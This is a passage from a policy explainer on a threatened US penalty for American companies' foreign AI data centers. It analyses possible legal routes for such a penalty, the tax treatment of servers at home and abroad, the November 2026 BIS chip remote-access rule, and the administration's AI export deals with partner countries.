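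The government could make that harder by combining the tariff with an export license. It did this for China in January, when the Commerce Department required Nvidia's H200 chips to be tested in the United States before delivery. That brought them into the country and made them subject to the tariff. If Commerce set the same condition for Finland, Trump would have something close to his "tremendous tax" without a vote in Congress. Companies would probably sue, arguing that a tariff on goods passing through the country is really an export tax.

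### Emergency powers allow a ban but not a tax

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. Trump used it in 2025 to impose tariffs on nearly every trading partner. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

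The same reasoning would almost certainly rule out using IEEPA to tax foreign data centers. The law lists nine kinds of action, including regulating, blocking and prohibiting, but does not mention taxes or duties. The government could not name any law in which the power to regulate included the power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so reading "regulate" to include taxation would have made part of the law unconstitutional. Tariffs under other laws, including Sections 232 and 301, are separate (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

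The government had also argued that a power to ban imports must include the milder power to charge for them. The Supreme Court rejected this, calling tariffs "different in kind, not degree" from the other powers in IEEPA. IEEPA is therefore more likely to let Trump forbid a foreign project than charge for it, even though he told companies that they could build abroad if they paid.

To ban foreign data centers, Trump would declare an emergency, probably citing his claim that China will take them, and prohibit American companies from the transactions needed to build them. IEEPA covers dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have any interest. That could include Google's contracts with Finnish builders, its power contract with Fortum and its dealings with its own Finnish subsidiary, Tuike Finland. If Trump sold exemptions, companies could argue that the payments were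 a tax.

Companies could also challenge the ban itself by arguing that a Finnish data center is not an extraordinary threat, and that Congress never meant IEEPA to stop ordinary construction in an allied country. Three of the six justices in the majority said that a president needs especially clear permission from Congress to use a power of such economic importance. The companies could also cite IEEPA's exemption for "informational materials," which judges relied on in 2020 to block Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. But the law includes the word "prohibit," so a ban would be easier to defend than a tax.

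Congress could end the emergency by passing a resolution, but Trump could veto it. Overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, far more seats than Democrats will have.

A court victory might also come too late to help. Trump's IEEPA tariffs lasted about a year, and the government collected more than $130 billion from them before they ended, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The administration imposed replacement tariffs under Section 122 within hours of the ruling against the first ones. A company could defeat one order against its data center and then face another under a different law.

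Early reports on the data center threat, including those by Bragg and Inquisitr, quoted no tax or trade lawyers. The closest legal commentary is about the Supreme Court's tariff ruling. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* describes the ruling as separating the president's power to regulate imports from Congress's power to tax. Endean, in *Delegations of the Taxing Power*, calls it a firm rejection of Trump's position but stresses that the Court described its task narrowly. The justices decided only whether IEEPA allows tariffs. They left open how far its other powers go, a question that a ban on foreign data centers would raise.

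### Limits on investment abroad

Since January 2025, the Treasury Department has barred some American investments in Chinese AI, advanced chips and quantum computing, and required investors to report others. Congress wrote a version of these rules into law in December 2025 and added a few other countries, including Russia and Iran. The rules don't cover Finland, Germany, India or the UAE, so Trump would need a new law or emergency order to restrict data centers there.

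President Lyndon Johnson issued such an order in 1968. To protect the dollar, he limited how much American companies could invest in their foreign operations and stopped most new transfers of capital to continental Western Europe. He relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act, whose wording Congress later reused in IEEPA. The limits lasted until 1974.

The precedent helps Trump because it involved ordinary business investment in friendly countries. But it is old, and Congress passed IEEPA partly because it thought presidents had stretched the earlier law too far. A similar order today might also miss a lot of data center capacity. Microsoft can use a Portuguese data center without investing in one by renting from Nscale. Google could borrow euros in Europe instead of sending dollars from California, unless the order also covered foreign borrowing.

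### Export licenses

Refusing export licenses would probably be the quickest way to stop an AI data center. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license for advanced chips on national security or foreign policy grounds, without action by Congress. The department's rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. Google could not easily avoid these rules by using its own AI chips at the Finnish sites, since it designs them in the United States and has them made in Asia.

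Chip shipments to the UAE have required a license for years, so the government already has control over Stargate UAE. Commerce has traditionally not required one for most shipments to American companies in Finland, and would have to extend the requirement to block shipments to Google there. It tightened its chip rules on November 16, four days before Trump's threat.

A refusal would raise no money, but the hypothetical $10 billion site from earlier would lose its $1 billion a year in earnings for as long as it had no chips. A refusal would affect ordinary cloud services less, because storage and many business programs can run on older or simpler chips.

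A refusal would be hard for companies to challenge. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the law that usually lets companies contest agency decisions in court. A company would have to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

The law bars Commerce from charging a fee for a license application. Nevertheless, in August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licenses. The arrangement was legally doubtful because it resembled both a license fee and an export tax, but neither company wanted to lose the sales by fighting it.

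### Informal pressure

Trump may not need to prove that he has any of these powers, because the government is a large customer of the technology companies and also regulates them. In 2022, the Defense Department chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion. The companies also need federal approval for some power lines and for large acquisitions.

Officials could quietly favor companies that cancel foreign projects. They could ask Microsoft to withdraw from the Sines project without defining a data center or deciding whether Microsoft or Nscale is the builder. A company that lost a contract for refusing could sue, but it would have to prove that was why it lost the contract, and suing might damage its relationship with its largest regulator.

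The chip tariff may offer the most leverage. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has described a broader tariff that would exempt companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. The administration could add a condition about foreign data centers to that exemption.

Losing the exemption from a 25% tariff on chips and servers would amount to a 15.6% tax on building an American data center, CCIA estimates in *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026). CCIA lobbies for technology companies and wants to keep the exemption, so it has an interest in a high estimate. By that estimate, a company that spends $100 billion a year on American data centers would pay $15.6 billion more each year, slightly more than Google plans to invest in Finland in total.

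Carrying out the threat would hurt Trump, though, because it would punish construction in the United States to discourage construction abroad.

### How current tax law already favors American sites

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which Trump signed in July 2025, gives companies a tax reason to keep their servers in the United States. It permanently allows them to deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment in the first year if they acquired it after January 19, 2025. Weaver's *Business Tax Provisions* says equipment used mainly outside the country does not qualify. Bloomberg Tax's *From TCJA to OBBBA* notes that this gives multinational companies an incentive to invest at home.

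A company that uses servers abroad has to deduct their cost over a longer period. It deducts the cost of computers evenly over five years, but the first year counts as only half a year, so it deducts 10% in the first year, 20% in each of the next four and the last 10% in the sixth.

The tax rules for American and foreign buildings are much closer. A company normally deducts the cost of a commercial building over 39 years if it is in the United States and 40 years if it is abroad. PwC's *The One Big Beautiful Bill Act permanently extends 100% bonus depreciation* (2025) describes an immediate deduction that the 2025 law created for some new American buildings. The deduction covers buildings used for manufacturing and similar production, so data centers generally do not qualify.

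The United States also imposes a minimum tax on some of the income that American companies earn through foreign subsidiaries. Its effective rate rose from 10.5% to 12.6% in 2026. A company can subtract 90% of the foreign tax it has paid on that income from its US tax bill, so it usually owes nothing more if the foreign rate is at least 14%, because 90% of 14% is 12.6%. Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and India all have rates above 14%.

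The 2025 law also ended an exemption that favored companies with a lot of foreign equipment. Previously, the minimum tax applied only to a subsidiary's profit above a 10% return on its buildings and machines. A subsidiary with $10 billion of servers could have earned up to $1 billion a year free of the tax. A company in a very low-tax country could now owe up to $126 million on that $1 billion.

### A worked example with $10 billion of servers

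The table compares $10 billion of servers in the United States with the same servers abroad. It assumes that the company has enough taxable profit to use its deductions and cannot deduct the hypothetical 10% levy.

| First year | Servers in the US | Servers abroad, owned by the US company | Servers abroad, owned by a foreign subsidiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction on the US company's own tax return | $10 billion | $1 billion | None |
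| US tax saved | $2.1 billion | $210 million | $0 to $126 million |
| Invented 10% levy | None | $1 billion | $1 billion, if Congress charges the US parent |
| Net effect | $2.1 billion saved | $790 million owed | $874 million to $1 billion owed |

Before the levy, the American site has a first-year tax advantage of $1.89 billion over servers that the US company owns abroad. Most of that is timing, because the company eventually deducts the full $10 billion and saves $2.1 billion in either place. At an assumed interest rate of 8% a year, waiting for the deductions abroad costs it about $360 million, or 3.6% of the price of the servers. The levy would cost nearly three times as much, and the company would never get it back.

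Many foreign data centers belong to local subsidiaries, as Google's planned sites in Finland do. In those cases, the US parent gets no direct deduction for the servers. A $1 billion deduction by the subsidiary instead lowers the income counted for the US minimum tax. This could save up to $126 million in US tax in a country with almost no corporate tax. It would normally save nothing in Finland, because Finnish tax already covers what the company would owe.

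The subsidiary would save Finnish tax instead. Finland lets companies deduct up to 25% of the remaining value of their machinery each year. At the 18% corporate rate planned for 2027, the deduction would save up to $450 million in the first year.

Congress cannot easily tax a Finnish company that does no business in the United States, so it would probably charge the American parent. The Supreme Court upheld a similar tax in *Moore v. United States* (2024), a one-time charge on American shareholders for income that their foreign companies had earned but not paid out. That ruling was about income, so a levy on the subsidiary's income would be more likely to survive a court challenge than one on the value of its servers.

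OpenAI would gain little from the American tax advantage, because it loses money and the deduction goes to whoever owns the servers it rents.

A broader chip tariff could more than cancel the advantage of building in the United States. The current exemption for American data centers helped $143.2 billion of computer processing units enter the country largely free of the tariff in the first half of 2026 (Hsiao, 2026, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*). The Commerce Department was due to give Trump a review of the market by July 1 but had not published one by late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). CCIA said the exemption was still under review in October.

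If Trump ended the exemption and extended the 25% tariff to complete servers, a company importing $10 billion of servers for an American site would pay $2.5 billion, or about $2 billion after deducting the tariff from its taxable income. Servers shipped directly to Finland would avoid the tariff. The hypothetical levy and slower deductions would together cost the company about $1.4 billion, so it would still pay less to put the servers in Finland.

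## What do the November 16 chip rules already restrict?

Since November 19, 2026, suppliers have needed a US license to send advanced AI chips to a data center if they know it will provide a large amount of computing to Chinese companies. The Commerce Department issued the rule on November 16, four days before Trump's threat. The rule restricts who may use a foreign data center but still lets American companies build one. Several chip and server makers have halted shipments to Asia because of it. As of December 5, there was no public report that a hyperscaler or OpenAI project had lost its chips.

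### How Chinese companies use American chips abroad

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced chips to China since 2022, but until November it did not restrict renting them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the Commerce Department's export rules, decided in 2009 that providing computing over a network was not an export. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could therefore legally train its models on them in a Malaysian data center.

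Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, gave up a $150 million contract to rent Blackwell Ultra chips in Indonesia after the new rule came out, according to Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China; Moonshot cancels US$ 150 million* (2026). Chinese companies also rent chips outside Southeast Asia. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rents Nvidia chips from Nscale in Norway and Iceland.

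Some Chinese companies may also have acquired Blackwell chips without a license through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Quartz (2026) traces this gap to May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, President Joe Biden's worldwide licensing system. In response, BIS (2026) issued guidance on May 31 that buyers with a Chinese parent company still needed a license wherever they were, but it let legitimate data centers keep running the chips they already had.

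Rented chips stay where they are, but other chips have ended up in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have reached the country, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That is more than the full planned capacity of Stargate UAE.

### What triggers a license

The new control applies worldwide. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives a detailed account of it. A supplier has to answer four questions:

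1. Does the shipment contain advanced AI chips, servers built around them, or related software and technology? Memory chips sold separately are not covered.
2. Will the data center serve companies with headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran? A company also counts if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places.
3. Will the data center provide those companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance"?
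4. Does the supplier know this at the time of the transaction?

If the answer to all four is yes, the supplier needs a license.

The headquarters test depends on where the parent company is based, even when a subsidiary in another country signs the contract. ByteDance rents from Nscale through a Singapore subsidiary called Spring, which counts as Chinese because its parent is. An independent Singaporean company would not count as Chinese under this test.

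Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, a tiny site by industry standards, which would need about 1 MW of power.

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. A Blackwell Ultra scores about 60,000, so 200 of them are enough. At a hypothetical rent of $5 per chip per hour, 200 chips would cost about $8.8 million a year. At that rate, Moonshot's $150 million contract would have stayed under the threshold only if it had lasted about 17 years or more.

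The rule adds up the computing in "linked" data centers, which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among them. Two linked sites that each provided 400 H100s to Chinese companies would together exceed the limit. This matters to Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose cloud regions consist of data centers linked in roughly this way.

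The rules may have a gap for unlinked sites. A Chinese company might be able to rent 700 H100s at each of ten separate data centers without triggering a license at any of them. That would be awkward for training, which needs fast links between chips, but it could work well for inference. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them abroad.

### What operators have to check

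US export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, so a supplier that suspects a Chinese tenant cannot protect itself by not asking. In practice, a data center operator will need to find out who ultimately owns each large customer, add up how much computing such customers use across its linked sites, and give its chip suppliers reliable answers. Morrison Foerster suggests operators consider separating the computing they provide to these customers from the rest.

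The checks continue after the chips arrive. If an operator in Thailand installs chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese AI company, the change of use can itself require a license. The rule also applies to American chips inside servers built by foreign companies.

These checks are easier than the ones a tax on AI training would require, because a cloud company knows whom it bills and how many chips each customer has booked. Ownership is hard to check because a customer can hide it behind a shell company.

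The rule regulates shipments of the chips according to how they will be used, though some news reports describe it as treating remote access as an export. Wiley concludes that BIS narrowed its 2009 position without fully reversing it. That distinction gives operators with existing Chinese customers some room to argue, and Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of past arrangements "contestable".

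BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments and may change later.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| November 16, 2026 | BIS releases the rule |
| November 19, 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| December 21, 2026 | Grace period ends for qualifying shipments already on their way |
| January 19, 2027 | Public comments close |
| February 17, 2027 | Operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold need a license to continue |

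An operator that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". This penalty more clearly threatens its supply of new chips than its use of chips it already has. The rule also has an exception for commercial recommender systems, the type of software that chooses videos for TikTok users, so the exception might cover some of ByteDance's work.

### Five countries with stricter rules

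BIS also added a license requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thought chips sent there might end up in China. Suppliers need the license even if no Chinese company will use the chips.

American companies are largely exempt. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) describes an exception for qualifying companies with US headquarters if the required reports are made. Morrison Foerster adds that the exception covers subsidiaries with an American parent. Microsoft could therefore equip its planned site in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, without a license, while a Malaysian competitor there would need one.

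The exception does not cover renting to Chinese companies. If Microsoft provided them with more than the threshold amount of computing in Johor Bahru, the worldwide control would still apply. It is less clear whether the exception applies when an American company rents chips that a local company owns. The exception can depend on either the recipient or the end user, so the answer may depend on which of these BIS considers Microsoft to be.

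### Does the rule answer Trump's worry about China?

Trump may have meant that China would take foreign data centers by renting the American chips in them. His administration had restricted such rentals the day before he spoke. He may have had that rule in mind, though he did not mention it in the remarks reporters quoted.

The rule and the threat apply in different cases. Google needs no license under the worldwide control to serve its own users from Finland, however large its sites there are, but the threatened penalty would still apply to them. ByteDance's use of Nscale's chips requires a license, but a tax on US companies would not apply to Nscale, which is British.

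In Malaysia, the rule gives Microsoft an advantage over local operators because BIS trusts American owners more to keep chips away from China. A tax on American companies would reduce or eliminate that advantage and encourage customers to use the operators that BIS trusts less.

The rule doesn't fully address Trump's concern. Smugglers already break the law, and a company willing to hide its Chinese owner from a landlord would hide it from BIS too. But better inspections would deal with smuggling and hidden ownership more directly than a tax on data centers in Finland or Germany.

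The rule and Trump's tax also came about differently. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to a press release from BIS (2026), and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were finishing it the week before its release. Trump announced the tax before telling his officials about it. In its press release, BIS also committed the United States to promoting American technology around the world for legitimate commercial use. A tax on the companies that supply that technology would make this harder.

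### Which shipments stopped?

Two separate halts followed the rule, and it is easy to confuse them.

Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, the two chipmakers in the *Financial Times* report that Deutscher cited, paused some deliveries to Chinese customers until they could get licenses. These were mostly chips that Chinese companies had designed themselves, not Nvidia chips bound for an American company's data center.

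They paused because another part of the rule makes manufacturers presume that certain advanced chips are for AI data centers unless they can show otherwise. Chinese designers could previously get an independent packaging or testing company to confirm that a chip fell outside the controls, but BIS has now limited that option. Morales (2026) explains in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that the presumption can cover chips for phones, televisions and cars because it applies to manufacturing methods that are about ten years old.

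The size of this first halt is unknown. Samsung did not stop all shipments to its Chinese customers, which include ByteDance and Kunlun, the AI chip business of the search company Baidu, according to 박's *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (2026). An industry source expected Washington to approve phone chips but warned that the wait could disrupt production. TSMC also put some non-Chinese chip developers on hold while it checked its own compliance, according to Faisal's *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (2026).

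The second halt is more relevant to foreign data centers. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, the *Financial Times* reported on November 26. Dell and Supermicro then told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026).

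Nvidia seems to have gone further than the rule required, at least if its halt included American buyers, who could qualify for the exception. It may have wanted time to work out which customers qualified. The Straits Times reported that it was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

By December 5, there was no public sign that either group of shipments had resumed. By then, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled since the rule, AIAIAI.FYI reports. The delayed business may still go ahead if BIS grants licenses.

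### What happens to Nscale and its customers?

Nscale has more to lose from the rule than any of the six American companies. Bloomberg reported on November 19 that Nscale must apply for a license to keep serving ByteDance from Norway and Iceland. ByteDance once accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue, according to Faisal's *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (2026), and Nscale was preparing for a stock market listing that would value it at $35 billion.

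Nscale's listing was already in doubt. Microsoft had cancelled a British data center project with the company in October, and Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, identified the cancellation as a threat to the listing. Microsoft cancelled before both the rule and Trump's threat, so neither can explain its decision.

The rule is relevant to two projects covered earlier, in Narvik and Sines, because Microsoft leases from Nscale there. Neither project needs a license to serve Microsoft or OpenAI. The risk is indirect, because losing ByteDance as a customer could make it harder for Nscale to borrow money for new sites. But the loss would also free thousands of Nvidia chips, and because chips are scarce, Nscale might find a new tenant for them quickly.

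The table shows how the rule affects four of the projects, as of December 5.

| Project | What the rule requires | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Google in Finland | No license to run Google's own services | None |
| Microsoft in Johor Bahru, Malaysia | Reports on chip shipments, but no license if it qualifies for the exception | Possible delay from Nvidia's halt |
| Microsoft and OpenAI in Narvik, Norway | No license to serve either company | Indirect, through Nscale's finances |
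| Stargate UAE | A license for advanced chips, as before | Little change |

The exception for American companies covers only the five added countries, so it does not apply to Stargate UAE. OpenAI and Oracle still depend on US licenses for the chips in Abu Dhabi, and the government could use the same licensing system to impose a wider penalty on foreign data centers.

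## How does the threat fit with the administration's own deals for data centers abroad?

The threat fits badly with the Trump administration's deals. Since July 2025, the administration has encouraged American companies to supply AI infrastructure to other countries. On November 23, 2026, three days after the threat, the Commerce Department announced a deal to allow up to 200,000 advanced chips into data centers that US companies run in Qatar. But the deals mostly promise chips or cooperation, and they do not rule out a tax on the companies involved.

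### The American AI Exports Program

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed one order to speed up federal permits for data centers in the United States and another to promote American AI abroad. The second, Executive Order 14320, led to the American AI Exports Program, which the Commerce Department launched that October, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*.

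Under the program, a group of companies proposes a package with five layers: hardware and related infrastructure, data systems, AI models, security, and applications. If the Commerce Department approves the package, American diplomats offer it to foreign buyers.

The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires the lead company to be American and bars companies from countries such as China. The first layer includes data center storage and cloud services, and applicants must explain who will build, own and operate the infrastructure. American companies that own data centers abroad can therefore take part, although a consortium could also sell its equipment to a foreign owner.

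Companies submitted 78 applications to the US AI export program by the end of June, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that this was three times as many as officials had expected.

Commerce named the first 33 groups on November 16, four days before the threat. A second phase, for companies pursuing a single foreign deal, was due to open on November 30 (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). The administration also reportedly planned to name OpenAI, Nvidia and other companies "national champions" to help them sell abroad (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*).

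A place in the catalog can bring faster export license reviews, introductions to foreign officials and referrals for federal financing. It does not guarantee a license, a loan or government support for a particular project. A company could therefore win a place and still owe a tax on the data center it builds for a foreign customer. Trump could also revoke the order behind the program at any time.

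### What other governments were promised

The administration has also made agreements with individual governments. The table lists the main ones that concern AI infrastructure.

| Partner | Date | Main promise | Does it commit the US to allow American-run sites? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | February 2025 | A joint plan to remove obstacles to large-scale American AI infrastructure in India | No, but it encourages them |
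| UAE | May 2025 | A 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, and Emirati investment in US data centers at least as large | Politically, but chips still need licenses |
| European Union | August 2025 | The EU intends to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips | No |
| United Kingdom | September 2025 | Cooperation on AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing | No, the memorandum is not binding |
| Japan | October 2025 | Cooperation on AI research and exports | No, the memorandum is not binding |
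| Saudi Arabia | November 2025 | An AI partnership, followed by approval of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for the state-backed company Humain | Only through chip approvals |
| Qatar | November 2026 | Up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 | Commerce agreed to authorize the chips |

Washington can easily set one of these deals aside, as it did with the British agreement. American companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain around the time of the signing, including the Microsoft and Google programs described earlier. Three months later, the United States suspended work on the agreement over trade disputes about issues such as food standards and Britain's digital services tax. The companies' investment plans were separate from the memorandum, so the suspension did not cancel them.

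The Gulf agreements still appear to be in force. When Commerce announced the Qatari deal, it compared the deal's security requirements to those in earlier deals in the region. The requirements cover physical access, remote access and checks on customers' identities.

The Qatari deal is the hardest to reconcile with the threat. Of the deal's 300,000 chips, 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and 200,000 are for data centers operated by US companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Nscale planned to install 100,000 chips on 230 MW in Narvik, Norway. At the same power per chip, the US-operated data centers in Qatar would need about 460 MW, more than twice as much as the first phase of Stargate UAE.

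If the government punished companies for building abroad by refusing licenses for those chips, it would break its agreement with Qatar. A tax would fit the deal better, because Commerce promised only to authorize the exports, which it values at "tens of billions of dollars". If the total were $20 billion and every chip cost the same, the American-run sites would receive about $13.3 billion of chips. A hypothetical 10% tax on those chips would cost their owners about $1.3 billion.

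Such a tax would also encourage Qatar to give more of the work to QAI. The deal reserves two-thirds of the chips for American operators, which Washington can supervise more easily than a foreign state company.

Trump had announced smaller commitments in Asia just before the threat. According to Prokerala's *Trump puts limits on Quad AI plan* (2026), the Philippines and Malaysia agreed to use American technology and services for their cloud infrastructure, and Trump did not indicate that the tax would apply to those agreements. If either government wants its data stored locally, an American supplier would need a data center in that country, which Trump threatened to penalize.

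### What is the Quad accelerator?

The Quad is a partnership between the United States, Australia, India and Japan. Its foreign ministers announced an AI accelerator in Atlanta on October 31, 2026, and its leaders endorsed it in Manila on November 17. The accelerator is a way to coordinate and fund AI projects in the Indo-Pacific, not a shared data center or laboratory.

The *Quad Leaders’ Summit Joint Press Release* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026) says its purpose is to support access to trusted "Super Intelligence", deployment and technical assistance across the region. According to a footnote, the other three countries use "Super Intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence.

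*Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans* (Jha, 2026) reports that the four countries planned more than $85 million in assistance to expand access to AI. That is less than 1% of the cost of the hypothetical $10 billion data center.

On November 20, Trump described the accelerator differently, saying it aligned the four countries "to develop superintelligence", which sounds like joint research on advanced models. He then said the United States would join only "on a limited basis" and added, "We're keeping it in this country," as Stan reported. He did not say which research or technology he would withhold.

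If "it" meant developing the most advanced models, the limit would hardly affect the accelerator the leaders had agreed to, which is about helping other countries use AI. But if "it" meant computing capacity, the limit would undermine the accelerator, because deploying AI across the Indo-Pacific is likely to require some data centers there. The first reading fits better with what Trump said in Manila three days earlier. According to *Trump pushes AI with Quad leaders amid China rivalry* (2026), he wanted AI to be "dominated by nations that share our values", a phrase that includes partners.

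### The case for building abroad

Supporters of exports argue that other countries will buy AI infrastructure from someone, and the United States should be the seller. A country that builds its systems around American chips and cloud services will train its engineers on them and write software for them, so switching to a Chinese supplier later would be expensive. Foreign sales also help pay for American research, and the US government can attach security conditions to the chips.

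The Commerce Department is the main proponent of this view within the government. William Kimmitt, its under secretary for international trade, said American leadership in AI depends on "our ability to export our AI to allies", according to the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). David Fogel, another Commerce official, called the competition with China "a race America has to win". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser in 2025, defended the Gulf deals by arguing that refusing to sell to Gulf countries would push them toward the Chinese technology company Huawei.

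The State Department also promotes AI trade with allies through Pax Silica, a partnership on AI and its supply chains. It expanded the partnership in June 2026, according to *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026). In August, it launched a program to speed up trade in AI-related materials, according to *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (PYMNTS, 2026).

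Chipmakers and cloud companies mostly agree, but they profit from the sales. *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) is more critical and argues that the administration should use the program as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. A company already planning to build in a country does not need diplomatic help to keep China out.

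The argument also depends on whether China can supply a replacement. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most of them in China. Qatar alone may now buy more than that from the United States through 2028. Chinese production has probably grown since Kessler's testimony. If a country chose Huawei once its supply improved, it might be hard to win back.

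This argument is stronger for the Gulf and Southeast Asia than for Finland. If Google abandoned its Finnish sites, its European users would probably get the same services from Google data centers elsewhere, not from Chinese ones. Some business customers might move to a European provider.

### The case for keeping capacity at home

Opponents of building abroad argue that computing power is scarce and strategically important. While chips are in short supply, every chip sent to Qatar is one that an American site cannot use. A foreign government can also change its laws, seize a data center or demand access to it, and the United States cannot protect a foreign site as easily as one in Ohio. Drone strikes have already hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf.

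Trump made a similar argument on November 20. According to Rainey, he thinks the most advanced AI must remain in American hands. Prokerala reports that he also said slow American permits could drive companies abroad. He had therefore not entirely dropped his September complaint about Google.

Vice President JD Vance had taken a narrower position in Paris in February 2025. He said the administration would ensure that the most powerful AI systems were built in the United States, but he also invited other countries to use American AI. Under that approach, companies could train their best models at home and run them abroad. A tax on all foreign data centers would apply even to those that only run models.

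In Congress, concern about the Gulf deals has focused more on security than on jobs. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, warned in May 2025 that chips sent there could end up in Chinese hands. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, also called for safeguards. More recently, Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of failing to enforce chip controls, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026). These positions don't imply support for Trump's tax, because better enforcement could address the lawmakers' concerns without it.

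President Joe Biden's administration came closer to limiting foreign capacity directly. Its AI Diffusion Rule offered large American cloud companies general approval to ship chips abroad if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and at least three-quarters across the United States and 18 close allies and partners, including Finland. A company that met these limits could have built in Finland without paying a penalty.

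The Trump administration never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it on November 19, when its new chip rules took effect, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule was designed to keep most of this capacity in the United States, and Trump complained about data centers moving abroad the day after it was rescinded.

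The economic argument for keeping data centers in the United States is weaker than the security argument. Data centers employ many people during construction but far fewer once they are running. American chip designers and cloud companies also earn money from data centers abroad.

### Could an exemption or matching investment reconcile them?

Trump could exempt partner countries from the tax or excuse companies and governments that invest enough in the United States. He offered neither exemption when he made the threat, and both are inferences from his administration's existing deals.

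An exemption for every country with an AI agreement would protect the projects in the Gulf, Britain, India and Japan. It would also cover Finland, the only example Trump gave, if the EU's promise to buy chips counted as an agreement. Excluding the EU from the exemption would keep the pressure on Google, but it would penalize construction in a NATO ally while exempting sites in the Gulf, which have raised more security concerns among members of Congress.

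Matching investment has a clearer precedent. The UAE agreed to invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Governments with large investment funds could accept similar terms. Finland would find it much harder, because matching Google's $15.1 billion would cost nearly 5% of its annual economic output.

If companies instead had to match each dollar they spent abroad with a dollar in the United States, most of the hyperscalers would already qualify. Google plans to spend roughly $7.5 billion a year in Finland, and its parent company spends far more than that in the United States. A one-for-one requirement would therefore let Trump claim that companies were putting America first, but it would not make Google move its Finnish sites. To change Google's plans, he would have to demand more American investment than the company already intended,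 and officials would have to judge what it would have built anyway.

A tax limited to training the most advanced models would fit existing policy better than either exemption. It would follow Vance's distinction and leave American companies free to run AI services for foreign customers. But it would probably not apply to much of what Google plans to do in Finland.

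## How did companies and host governments respond, and has any project changed?

Microsoft has defended its foreign data centers since Trump's threat, but no company is known to have cancelled, delayed, shrunk or moved a foreign project because of it. Little public information is available, and only 15 days passed between the threat and December 5. Technology shares fell sharply on the day Trump spoke, though a sell-off in AI shares had already begun.

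### What the companies have said

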